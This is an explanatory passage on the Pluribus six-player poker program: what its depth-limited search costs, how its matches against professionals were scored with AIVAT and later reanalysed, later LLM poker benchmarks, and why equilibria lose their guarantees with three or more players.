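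Even with correct ranges, solving the rest of the hand guarantees Pluribus an optimal strategy only if two players remain. If three or more remain, its strategy is optimal only when they all follow the same solution.

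## What the search costs and why stopping early made six players feasible

Pluribus takes 1 to 33 seconds per search on a single server. It can search that fast only because it leaves out most of what could happen later in the hand. Each additional player multiplies both the possible deals and the possible betting sequences.

### How the game grows with each player

After the flop, 49 cards remain unseen, so one player could hold any of 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 hands. Those two cards leave 47 for the next player, who could hold any of 1,081 hands. The players after that could hold 990, 903, 820 and 741. The number of joint private deals is therefore

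- 1,176 × 1,081 = 1,271,256 for two players,
- 1,271,256 × 990 ≈ 1.26 billion for three,
- 1.26 billion × 903 × 820 × 741 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁷ for six.

A simplified game with one bet size and no raises shows how the number of betting sequences grows with the number of players, n. In each round, either everyone checks, or one player bets and each of the others calls or folds, which makes 1 + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences. The table also gives the number of sequences for all three rounds from the flop to the river, and the number of combinations of continuation strategies when every player at a leaf has four to choose from.

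| Players on the flop | Joint private deals | Betting sequences on the flop | Betting sequences to the end of the hand | Combinations at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 million | 5 | 53 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.26 billion | 13 | 445 | 64 |
| 4 | 1.14 × 10¹² | 33 | 3,153 | 256 |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | 193 | 124,825 | 4,096 |

A search to the end of the hand must also cover 49 possible turn cards and, after each, 48 possible river cards. With these cards, the stripped-down game can play out in about 106,000 ways after a given flop with two players, and in 292 million ways with six. A search that stops before the turn card covers only 5 sequences with two players and 193 with six. Stopping early therefore makes the search about 21,000 times smaller for two players and 1.5 million times smaller for six.

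### How the solver avoids listing every deal

Storing one byte for each of the 6.9 × 10¹⁷ deals would take 690 million gigabytes. The six separate ranges that Pluribus keeps come to only 7,956 numbers, and the program can recover the probability of any deal from them by multiplication:

P(h₁, …, h₆) ∝ r₁(h₁) · r₂(h₂) · … · r₆(h₆)

Here rᵢ(hᵢ) is the probability of hand hᵢ in player i's range, and any deal that uses the same card twice has probability zero. The probabilities can be multiplied because the program assumes each player acts only on their own cards and public information. Given the betting, one player's cards then affect the probabilities of another's only because no card can be dealt twice.

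CFR stores regrets by information set, so they don't multiply with the number of players either. The largest search tree in Li and Huang's 2026 work on parallel CFR has 853 public states. With two players, it has about 1.08 billion positions (853 × 1,271,256) but only about two million information sets (853 × 2 × 1,176). With six players and the same 853 public states, there would be 5.9 × 10²⁰ positions and about six million information sets. A real six-player tree would have more public states, but the gap would be just as large.

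The solver still has to work out how well a hand does against everything the opponents could hold. With one opponent, it can do this exactly with a few sums. To find the total weight of the opposing hands compatible with the ace and king of spades, Li and Huang's program takes the weight of the opponent's whole range, subtracts the hands that contain the ace and those that contain the king, and adds back the one hand with both, which it has subtracted twice. This avoids summing over 1,081 hands. With five opponents the calculation is much harder, because no two opponents can hold the same card.

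In large subgames, Pluribus avoids the calculation by using Monte Carlo CFR. Each pass samples a single deal, so the work per pass doesn't depend on the number of possible deals. But a single deal may be unrepresentative, so the regrets are noisy and become reliable only after many passes.

Sampling also avoids evaluating all 4,096 combinations of continuation strategies at a six-player leaf. Each pass tries all four strategies for the player it is updating and draws one for each of the others, so it plays out the hand four times. The search stores only four regret totals for each player's information set at the leaf.

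### What the three programs used

The table compares Pluribus with the two programs that had beaten professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

| | Libratus | DeepStack | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Computing before play | about 15 million core hours | more than 1 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |
| Search on the flop | rarely | yes, with range-dependent values | yes, with continuation strategies if three or more players see the flop |
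| Hardware during play | 1,400 processor cores | designed for one graphics processor | 28 processor cores, under 128 GB of memory |

Three published figures for Libratus's hardware agree if each compute node had two 14-core processors, as the node that ran Pluribus did. Brown and Sandholm give 100 CPUs for its live play, and a university announcement republished by Technology Networks as *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* gives 1,400 cores. *Life Isn’t Chess*, from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose Bridges machine ran both programs, gives 50 nodes. Those 50 nodes would then have 100 processors and 1,400 cores.

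PSC also gives a larger figure of about 600 nodes for the whole January 2017 match, including the work Libratus did each night to improve its strategy. Libratus typically picked three bet sizes that its opponents had favoured in the first betting round and that were missing from its blueprint, then computed responses to them.

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using less than 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimate that the run would have cost about $144 at the 2019 price of spare cloud capacity, or 1.2 cents per core hour. At the same price, Libratus's core hours would have cost roughly $175,000. The $144 covers only the final run, not the earlier versions that Brown and Sandholm used to choose Pluribus's bet sizes.

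Pluribus takes an average of 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself, about half the time professionals usually need. For comparison, AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 graphics processors in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, and Deep Blue used 480 custom chips in its 1997 chess match against Garry Kasparov. Brown told PSC that he didn't think anybody had expected it to be that cheap.

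Search explains much of the difference in preparation. Libratus usually played the first two betting rounds straight from its blueprint, so the blueprint had to treat every hand on those rounds separately. It also used 2.5 million groups of hands on the turn and 1.25 million on the river. Pluribus can use only 200 groups per round because from the flop onward it never plays directly from its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm chose the size of Pluribus's blueprint so that a compressed copy would fit into 128 GB of memory during play. A finer blueprint would have played better, but it would have needed more memory or slowed the search.

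### The case for stopping early

In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement that made six-player poker possible. Their explanation relies on four claims:

1. Strong play requires search from the flop onward.
2. With more than three players on the flop, a search to the end of the hand is infeasible.
3. Range-dependent leaf values, which DeepStack used, are too expensive for six players.
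4. A few continuation strategies are enough to value the leaves.

If all four claims are true, then of the methods known in 2019, only a search that stopped early and used continuation strategies could have produced a strong six-player program at a reasonable cost. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Whether strong play needs search on the flop

Search clearly helped the two-player programs. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program.

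| Version of Libratus | Result in mbb/game |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with its rarest actions removed on the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Re-solving, using only bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| Re-solving as in the match against professionals | 63 ± 28 |

The small difference between the last two rows indicates that Libratus did not win mainly by making bets its opponent had to round. But nearly all the search in this test was on the turn and river. Brown and Sandholm wrote that Libratus's kind of search would probably not have improved on its blueprint in the first two rounds. The blueprint already kept every hand separate in those rounds, while a search from the flop through the river would have had to merge hands to finish in time.

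Libratus shows that a program with a sufficiently detailed blueprint can beat specialists without searching on most flops. But Libratus used 15 million core hours for the two-player game, and an equally detailed six-player blueprint would be far larger. The claim that a program needs search on the flop to play well is more convincing when limited to programs whose blueprints are coarse and take little compute to produce.

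More recent work shows how far a program can get without search. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes a player's cards and the betting as input and returns a probability for each action. Such networks learn by comparing the result of a hand with the expected result. This signal is noisy in poker because good players randomise, so the result of a bet on the flop depends partly on random choices made on the turn and river. GAE, the standard way of calculating the signal, includes that noise. Fan and Farina remove much of it by training a second network to estimate the value of every action, then averaging over the actions a player might have taken later instead of using only the one drawn.

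Fan and Farina's two-player program beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/game over a million hands, after about 63 hours of training on four consumer graphics cards. They don't consider this a decisive win. Neither program searches, and a commercial program that uses search beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/game. The result weakens the idea that a program needs search to play well, but doesn't show that one could beat top professionals without it.

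### Whether a search could run to the end of the hand

Brown and Sandholm say that useful search on the flop with more than three players is "likely infeasible" without a depth limit. They don't report trying it, so the support for this claim comes from how quickly the game grows as players are added. In the stripped-down game above, going from three players to four multiplies the number of deals by 903 and the number of betting sequences to the end of the hand by seven. With sampling, the solver doesn't have to go through all the deals, but it still has to learn a strategy for the turn and river in every one of those betting sequences.

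Pluribus stops its search early even with three players. Flops with four or more players are probably uncommon among professionals, but without a depth limit, Pluribus would have had to play them from its coarse blueprint or merge hands heavily in its search.

Faster solvers have changed this less than one might expect. Li and Huang divided each CFR iteration into seven stages and split the work in each stage among several processor threads, by information set or by public state. Each iteration gives the same result as an ordinary CFR iteration but takes less time. They tested the method on two-player no-limit hold'em, with searches that stopped at the end of the betting round. The tests ran on a desktop machine with five threads and one graphics processor for the leaves.

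| Betting round | One thread | Five threads | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 8.1 ms | 3.5 ms | 2.3 times |
| Flop | 181 ms | 54 ms | 3.3 times |
| Turn | 173 ms | 52 ms | 3.3 times |
| River | 160 ms | 47 ms | 3.4 times |

The speedup is less than fivefold because the extra threads don't help with leaf evaluation and compete for memory access. At 54 ms per iteration, the program completes about 90 iterations in five seconds on its largest flop tree. DeepStack ran 1,000 iterations for each flop decision, according to Moravčík and colleagues, though on smaller trees and with an older form of CFR. Li and Huang also compared their solver with PokerRL, an open-source program, on the same river subgame. In the same amount of time, their solver reached about one seventh of PokerRL's exploitability.

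These gains are useful for two-player programs and let real-time solving run on a desktop computer instead of a supercomputer. But a solver that is 3.4 times faster cannot offset the extra computation that even one more player adds if the search has to run to the end of the hand.

### Whether range-dependent values were too expensive

For six players, the ranges alone would give a value network 7,956 numbers as input, three times as many as for two, and the network would have to return about as many values. A modern network could easily handle that, but producing the training examples would be difficult because it requires solving larger subgames with more varied combinations of ranges. Even with more hardware, the network may have no single correct answer to learn, because a subgame with three or more players can have several equilibria with different values.

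Brown and Sandholm wrote only that the approach "may not be feasible" in six-player poker, in their supplement. That was a reasonable judgement in 2019, but later work has weakened it more than the other three claims. Li and Huang's faster training and parallel leaf evaluation, both for two players, make the amount of computation look less prohibitive, but they don't show that a six-player network would learn useful values.

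### Whether four continuation strategies are enough

The direct evidence again comes from two-player games, namely the flop hold'em test with up to 16 continuations and Modicum's wins with four continuations on the flop. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* suggests that so few might be enough in larger games too, because in many games an opponent's plans fall into a few types, such as attacking along one of the three lanes in the video game Dota 2.

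With six players, Brown and Sandholm report results only for four strategies. They didn't publish a comparison with one, two or ten, so their results don't show whether fewer would have been enough or more would have made Pluribus stronger. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), a study of players who can see only a few moves ahead, also describes the method as working beyond two-player zero-sum games. For poker, that assessment depends on Pluribus's success against professionals, in matches that tested the whole program at once.

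### The estimate of five orders of magnitude

Brown and Sandholm estimate that depth-limited search reduces the computing resources and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. They are comparing Pluribus with a six-player program that always searches to the end of the hand, which nobody has built.

The estimate is plausible. In the simplified game, stopping before the turn made the six-player tree 1.5 million times smaller. In the two-player flop hold'em test, solving to the end of the game would have made the subgame about 10,000 times larger, and adding players increases that factor.

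The observed savings are smaller. Pluribus used about 1,200 times fewer core hours than Libratus before play and 50 times fewer cores during play, even though its game was much larger. Some of the savings came from improvements to CFR that sped up training. Allocating memory only for betting sequences that came up in training also cut memory use by more than half.

Brown and Sandholm published no tests of what each part of Pluribus contributes because they considered such tests too expensive. Matches between different versions of the program would have been cheaper than matches against humans. After 10,000 hands against professionals, the standard error was 25 mbb/game, even with a correction for luck. If the variability were the same, reducing the standard error to 5 mbb/game would take 250,000 hands. At 20 seconds per hand, that is about two months of continuous play, or less with several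 games running in parallel. This would be enough to detect a difference of 10 mbb/game between a version with four continuation strategies and a version with one. However, a version that does better against other versions of the program might not do better against people.

### Search compared with more training

In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He was describing the work that led to Libratus, which played two-player poker, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of search in Pluribus.

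The tests that Brown and Sandholm published in 2017 show a large effect, but over a range far narrower than a factor of 100,000. In the larger flop hold'em game, re-solving the last betting round with a 200-group blueprint reduced exploitability almost as much as using 150 times as many groups without re-solving.

### Search in other games with hidden information

Search has since helped programs reach superhuman strength in two games with far more hidden information than poker, one of which is Stratego. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in about 10³³ ways. That is too many for a program to keep a probability for each, as Pluribus does for the 1,326 possible hands in poker. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which combines a network trained by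 self-play with search during the game. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions and fallen short of the best human players.

Pluribus begins a search with every deal that an outside observer would consider possible. In Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, the corresponding set of positions is too large to list. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which uses a form of search that doesn't require listing them and beat the world's best human player at the game.

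Both games have two players and are zero-sum, so neither program had to deal with several independent opponents. Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game, has three players, but two form a team against the third. Fan and Farina beat PerfectDou, the previous best Dou Dizhu program, with the same search-free training method they used for poker. They consider CFR-style methods hard to apply to Dou Dizhu because a player may have thousands of legal moves and an information set contains about 10²³ positions on average.

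## What the matches against professionals showed

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals in two formats, for 10,000 hands each. In the first, five professionals played at a table with one copy of Pluribus. In the second, one professional played against five copies. Both published scores include a correction for luck, without which Pluribus lost chips in the first format.

| | Five professionals, one Pluribus | One professional, five copies |
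|---|---|---|
| Professionals | five at a time, from a pool of 13 | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's margin | 47.7 mbb/game | 32.7 mbb/game |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Two-sided 95% interval | −1 to 97 | 3 to 62 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts the average. The p-value is the probability that a player who only breaks even would do at least this well. Brown and Sandholm set the threshold at 0.05, and both p-values were below it.

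### Five professionals and one Pluribus

The 13 professionals were Anthony Gregg, Daniel McAulay, Dong Kim, Greg Merson, Jacob Toole, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou, Linus Loeliger, Michael Gagliano, Nicholas Petrangelo, Sean Ruane, Seth Davies and Trevor Savage. Each had won at least $1 million playing poker. Every day the organisers picked five of those who had volunteered and drew their seats at random. Play typically lasted four hours a day. The professionals usually played four tables at once, at about 180 hands an hour, with no time limit on decisions. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to collude and did not let them use software for advice.

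Each professional kept one alias throughout, so the others could learn how that person played without knowing who it was. Everyone knew which opponent was the program, Pluribus.

Pay depended on results:

pay per hand = $1 + $0.005 · X

Here X is the player's win rate in mbb/game, corrected for luck and limited to the range from −120 to 120. A player therefore earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, and the 13 professionals shared $50,000. The organisers divided any winnings or losses beyond the limits among all the players. One mbb/game was worth half a cent per hand, as in an ordinary game with a $5 big blind. These stakes were low for people who had won millions, and nobody could lose money, but better play paid more. Players learned their corrected scores only after the match.

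The professionals played 10,013 hands, but Brown and Sandholm left out the last 13 because they had planned for 10,000. Pluribus gained about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands, so including them would have raised its win rate for the whole match by 3 mbb/game, to 50.9 mbb/game.

Pluribus learned without any human games, so its play is also an independent check on what professionals believe about poker. Professionals consider it a mistake to enter a hand by just calling the big blind, except from the small blind. Pluribus did this early in its training but gradually stopped. Professionals also advise against opening the betting on a new round after ending the previous one with a call, but Pluribus does this far more often than they do.

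### One professional and five copies of Pluribus

Chris Ferguson won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2000. Darren Elias holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Brown and Sandholm describe him as elite at this specific form of poker. Both played at home on their own schedule, and neither knew who the other was. Elias usually played four tables at once and Ferguson one. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000.

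The five copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude against the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are.

To reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. The copy breaks even on average against five other copies, so the subtraction doesn't favour either side. If the human and the copy both folded in the first round after the same betting, the hand counted as zero.

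Elias lost 40.2 mbb/game (standard error 21.9, p = 0.033). Ferguson lost 25.2 mbb/game (standard error 20.2, p = 0.106), so his result alone does not establish that Pluribus was better. Brown and Sandholm suggest that luck, skill or his habit of folding in unfamiliar spots may explain his smaller loss. Their results differ by 15 mbb/game, with a standard error of about 30, so the difference doesn't show which of the two men played better.

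This format is close to the test that defines a Nash equilibrium, in which one player changes strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. If Pluribus's strategy had a large best-response gap, a person could in principle have made money against the five copies. Two people each played 5,000 hands without making money, but neither was computing a best response.

### How AIVAT takes luck out of the score

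The correction is a version of AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", which Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) introduced in *AIVAT* for evaluating players in games with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm adapted it to more than two players. Whenever a card is dealt or Pluribus acts, the evaluator knows the probability of each thing that could have happened, and replaces the result v̂ with

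v̂ − ṽ(a\*) + Σ σ(a) · ṽ(a)

Here a\* is the card or action that came up, σ(a) is the probability of each possible card or action a, and ṽ(a) is an estimate of what the hand is worth after a. The formula lowers the score after a lucky card, when ṽ(a\*) is higher than the average estimate, and raises it after an unlucky one.

Suppose Pluribus and one opponent have each put $2,000 into the pot and are all-in before the river. Pluribus wins with three quarters of the remaining cards, so its average result is 3/4 × $2,000 − 1/4 × $2,000 = $1,000. The table shows the corrected score with exact estimates and with poor estimates of $1,500 for a win and −$1,000 for a loss.

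| River card | Probability | Actual result | Corrected, exact estimates | Corrected, poor estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus wins | 3/4 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,375 |
| Pluribus loses | 1/4 | −$2,000 | $1,000 | −$125 |
| Average | | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Exact estimates remove the luck entirely, while poor ones leave some of it. The average is right for any estimates chosen in advance, because ṽ(a\*) is on average equal to the sum that the formula adds back.

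The same formula applies to Pluribus's own random choices. If Pluribus calls with a certain hand half the time, luck partly determines whether it calls when its opponent is bluffing. The evaluator works backwards from the end of the hand, making a correction at every card and every decision by Pluribus.

AIVAT also averages over all the hands Pluribus might have played the same way. It can do this because opponents can't see Pluribus's cards, so they would have acted the same whatever it held. Suppose Pluribus calls a $1,000 bet into a $1,000 pot and loses. If 40 percent of the hands it would have called with beat the opponent's hand, the call scores 0.4 × $2,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $200 instead of −$1,000.

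In two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result by 68 percent, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it by 18 percent.

### The uncorrected score and later reanalysis

Brown and Sandholm published the hands from the first match. Using these hands, Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost 70 mbb/game before AIVAT's correction, or about 700 big blinds over the match. The standard error of that figure is 88 mbb/game, so it is compatible with anything from a heavy loss to a large win. AIVAT raised the score by 118 mbb/game. Luck alone would move an uncorrected score that far, up or down, in nearly one match in five. Without AIVAT, the match would have needed about 124,000 hands, or about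 five months at the pace it was played, to reach the standard error of 25 mbb/game that AIVAT achieved.

Outsiders cannot repeat the full correction because it requires the probability of every action Pluribus might have taken with every hand, and those probabilities are unpublished. Kim and Sandholm didn't have them either, although Sandholm is one of Pluribus's two creators, so they could correct only for the cards.

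| Method | Pluribus's win rate, mbb/game | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −70 | 88 |
| Cards only, with linear estimates | −98 | 85 |
| Cards only, with a newer statistical model | −25 | 99 |
| The same, giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates | −22 | 75 |
| Full AIVAT, as published in 2019 | 48 | 25 |

The three card-only scores are all negative, but their errors are so large that none is inconsistent with the published result. Kim and Sandholm were testing methods and did not try to settle how good Pluribus is. They say that settling this would realistically require access to Pluribus's strategies.

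Their main warning is that AIVAT is fair only if the evaluator chooses its estimates before seeing the hands. By fitting estimates to the Pluribus hands afterwards, they produced results in which all 14 players, including Pluribus, won more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because the winnings at a table must add up to zero. By choosing other estimates, they could "prove" either that any given player had won or that the player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. They stress that Brown and Sandholm's results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake. Still, only the program's creators have been able to carry out the calculation behind the 47.7 figure.

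### Why the matches cannot rank the professionals

AIVAT could do little to reduce the variance in the human players' own scores. A person can't give the probability of every action with every possible hand, and Pluribus plays only a small part in most of the hands that two humans contest. Brown and Sandholm therefore used a simpler correction, subtracting from each player's result the amount Pluribus's blueprint would be expected to win in that seat, given everyone's private cards.

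The remaining standard errors are very large. The professional who played the most hands, 9,121, won 141.8 mbb/game with a standard error of 85.8. Another won 229.7 with a standard error of 177.6, and the one who played the fewest hands, 488, lost 492.5 with a standard error of 515.4. All 13 of the 95 percent confidence intervals include zero.

Weighted by the number of hands, the professionals' scores average about 15 mbb/game in their favour. With five of them at the table, that corresponds to a loss of about 73 mbb/game for Pluribus, close to its uncorrected loss. So adjusting for the private cards alone doesn't put Pluribus ahead. Its published win also depends on corrections for later cards, for its own random choices and for the other hands it could have held. These corrections are legitimate, but the raw chip counts show Pluribus losing.

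### Whether "superhuman" is justified

The two-sided interval for the first match just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm chose a one-tailed test because they wanted to know only whether Pluribus was profitable, and on that test the result is significant. The first match alone is not strong evidence, but the second involved different people and gave a clearer result. A player who only broke even in both formats would do this well overall about once in 500 attempts. This calculation, like the published p-values, treats the hands as independent samples, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge may not be exactly true because people can change how they play during a match.

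Winning money at a table of professionals also doesn't show that a player is better than the best of them. A player can win 48 mbb/game by taking a lot from two weaker opponents while losing a little to the strongest. Ruling this out would require comparing Pluribus's win rate with that of the best professional at the same tables, and the individual scores are too noisy for that. Maugin and Cazenave (2025) remark in *SpinGPT* that one top professional finished roughly even, but with standard errors of 86 or more, finishing even is weak evidence of a player's strength. The match against Elias is the most direct evidence that Pluribus was better than a particular elite player.

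The professionals also had little time to look for weaknesses. Each played fewer than 10,000 hands against Pluribus, while the four specialists who lost to Libratus played 30,000 each on average. Pluribus does not adapt, so an opponent who found a weakness could keep exploiting it. Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. They suggest this may be because their methods were not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee with six players either, so people could learn to beat it too.

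The fixed aliases and the program's open identity gave the professionals a fair chance to study it. Brown and Sandholm had said in advance that their goal was a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, and they did not claim to have found an equilibrium. They regard 48 mbb/game as a very high win rate against such a group.

Finally, the matches didn't test Pluribus with unequal stacks or in tournaments. Every player began every hand with 100 big blinds, whereas the stacks in an ordinary cash game soon become unequal. Tournaments differ more from the matches, because doubling one's chips does not double one's chance of winning, as Maugin and Cazenave explain.

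The results make it likely that Pluribus was a winning player against elite professionals under these conditions. Whether a professional could learn to beat it over 100,000 hands remains unknown.

### Later programs and the number of players they faced

There appear to be no later published six-player results against professionals or against Pluribus itself. Brown and Sandholm did not release the program because people play poker for money, and they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefit. They published pseudocode instead, so other researchers can build a similar program but can't run new matches with Pluribus.

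Most later tests have involved two players, even when the program was meant for more. Maugin and Cazenave built SpinGPT for Spin & Go, a fast three-player tournament. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional, then, in a second round, on 270,000 hands from a commercial solver. Even the solver hands from three-player games had only two players left after the flop. They tested the version from the first round against Slumbot, the two-player program that Modicum had also beaten. SpinGPT went all-in far too often with deep stacks, so they replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones. With that change, it won by 134 ± 129 mbb/game over 30,000 hands. They knew of no strong program for the three-player format that they could have used as an opponent.

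The commercial program behind *GTO Wizard Benchmark* also has published results only for two-player play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* describes it as the strongest no-limit hold'em program based on its win over Slumbot, but that win does not show how it would do with six players.

The commercial program has served as the opponent for several language models. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a model written advice from expert players that fits the current situation, and limits its choices to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/game to the program, compared with 132 ± 25 without it. Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 to 80. Newer models have since replaced both. These matches, too, had two players.

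In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven language models played each other in 50 tournaments of 20 hands, with each model starting with $1,000 in chips. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 tournaments and gained $15,730 overall. It averaged about $315 per tournament with a standard error of about $100, so its lead is probably real. Grok 4 came second with $3,705, but its average gain of $74 per tournament is only slightly larger than its standard error of $64. The ranking only compares the models with one another, because none of them has a known strength against professionals at a full table.

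Some tests are too short to show which player is better. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) covers six-player hold'em and also has each model play 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won 2,355 mbb/game, while the larger GPT-5 lost 730. The standard deviation measured in the AIVAT paper for uncorrected two-player hands implies a standard error of about 1,300 mbb/game after 100 hands, so a gap of that size between two equal players would not be unusual.

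Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, compare several training methods, including CFR, for three to six players without playing any matches. They score each strategy on artificial situations by how closely it agrees with a simple formula for good play. They built this formula in place of a full solver, so a high score doesn't show that a strategy would win.

### Making such matches shorter

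Six-player results are lacking partly because they require so many hands. Checking the score after every hand and stopping once it becomes significant can shorten a match, but it produces false winners. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 matches of up to 5,000 hands in which neither side had an advantage. Stopping as soon as the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero would have produced a false winner in 61 percent of them.

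Their method replaces the ordinary interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each hand, wide enough that all of them together contain the true win rate with 95 percent probability:

P(μ ∈ CIₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

Here μ is the true win rate and CIₜ is the interval after t hands. Since the guarantee covers every t at once, the organiser can stop the match at any point. The method applies this to scores corrected by AIVAT, and its estimates can improve during the match. The estimates for each hand may use only earlier hands, to avoid the problem Kim and Sandholm described.

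Li and colleagues tested the score-correction method on 71,439 two-player hands among 15 language-model players. To measure a win rate to within one big blind per hand, they needed a median of 74 times as many hands with uncorrected scores as with corrected ones. But one big blind per hand is 1,000 mbb/game, about twenty times Pluribus's winning margin. In simulations, the method detected a true advantage of 100 mbb/game within 5,000 hands 81 percent of the time.

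These figures come from an approximate form of the confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only in the long run. It wrongly found an advantage in 10.4 percent of the simulated matches that had none, about twice the intended rate. An exact form avoids this, but it reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37. It also requires a proven limit on how large a corrected score can be, which Li and colleagues have for the toy game Leduc hold'em but not for no-limit hold'em.

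A six-player match against people would benefit less from this method. The organisers would know only one of the six strategies, so AIVAT could remove less of the luck, and the method assumes that opponents do not change how they play. The confidence sequence that allows early stopping is also wider than an ordinary interval at any given number of hands. Even the ordinary two-sided interval for Pluribus's first match included zero after 10,000 hands, so organisers using this method would have had to continue the match.

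## What equilibrium means with three or more players

Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus by its winnings against people partly because game theory has no agreed standard for a good strategy at a six-player table. A Nash equilibrium still exists, but most of what makes it useful in two-player poker depends on having only one opponent.

### What an equilibrium gives two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria have three useful properties:

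- **One value.** Every equilibrium gives player 1 the same average winnings, v.
- **A guarantee.** Player 1's equilibrium strategy earns at least v against any opponent.
- **Free combination.** If each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

A single chain of inequalities explains all of them. Let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be two equilibria, and let u be player 1's average winnings. Then

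u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

The first and third steps hold because player 1 is playing a best response. The second and fourth hold because player 2 is too, and in a zero-sum game player 2's best response minimizes player 1's winnings. The chain starts and ends with the same result, so all four results are equal. Strategy a therefore earns v against both b and b′, and no opponent can reduce its winnings below v. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) states the same fact as the minimax theorem, which says that v is both the most player 1 can guarantee and the lowest amount to which player 2 can hold player 1.

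With two opponents, the argument fails because each maximises their own winnings, possibly at the other's expense, rather than minimising player 1's. Requiring all three players' winnings to add up to zero doesn't help because, as Brown and Sandholm point out, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and pays or collects the difference.

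### Combining equilibria in the Lemonade Stand game

Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand game to show that strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Three players choose places on a ring at the same time, and each wants to be as far as possible from the nearest other player. They are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced. On a ring with 12 places, numbered 0 to 11, the evenly spaced sets are 0, 4, 8; 1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 10; and 3, 7, 11.

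Suppose that each player works out an equilibrium alone, and the three happen to find different ones.

| Equilibrium the player follows | Place | Planned distance to the nearest player | Actual distance | Best distance available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3, by moving to 1 or 2 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3, by moving to 8 or 9 |

Each player has computed a correct equilibrium strategy, but the three strategies together are not an equilibrium. If each player picked an evenly spaced arrangement and a place in it at random, the three would be evenly spaced with probability 1/72.

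*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the programming competition that the game comes from, which used a different scoring rule. When all three players choose separate places, each earns the sum of the distances to the neighbours on either side, in dollars, so together they always earn $24. Under that rule, 0, 5 and 10 is an equilibrium. The players earn $7, $10 and $7, and none can earn more by moving.

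Combining equilibria can still produce play that is far from an equilibrium. If the players follow the same three equilibria as before but take places 0, 1 and 2, the middle player earns $2 instead of the planned $8, and could earn $10 by moving to the far side of the ring. The organisers chose the game because they wanted programs that could settle on an equilibrium with strangers, not just compute one.

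### The rules of three-player Kuhn poker

A small poker game has the same problems as the Lemonade Stand game, even though it isn't built around coordination.

Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the fourth card stays hidden. Player 1 may check or bet one chip. As long as everyone has checked, the next player has the same choice. After a bet, each of the other players in turn calls or folds, and nobody can raise. The remaining player with the highest card wins the pot.

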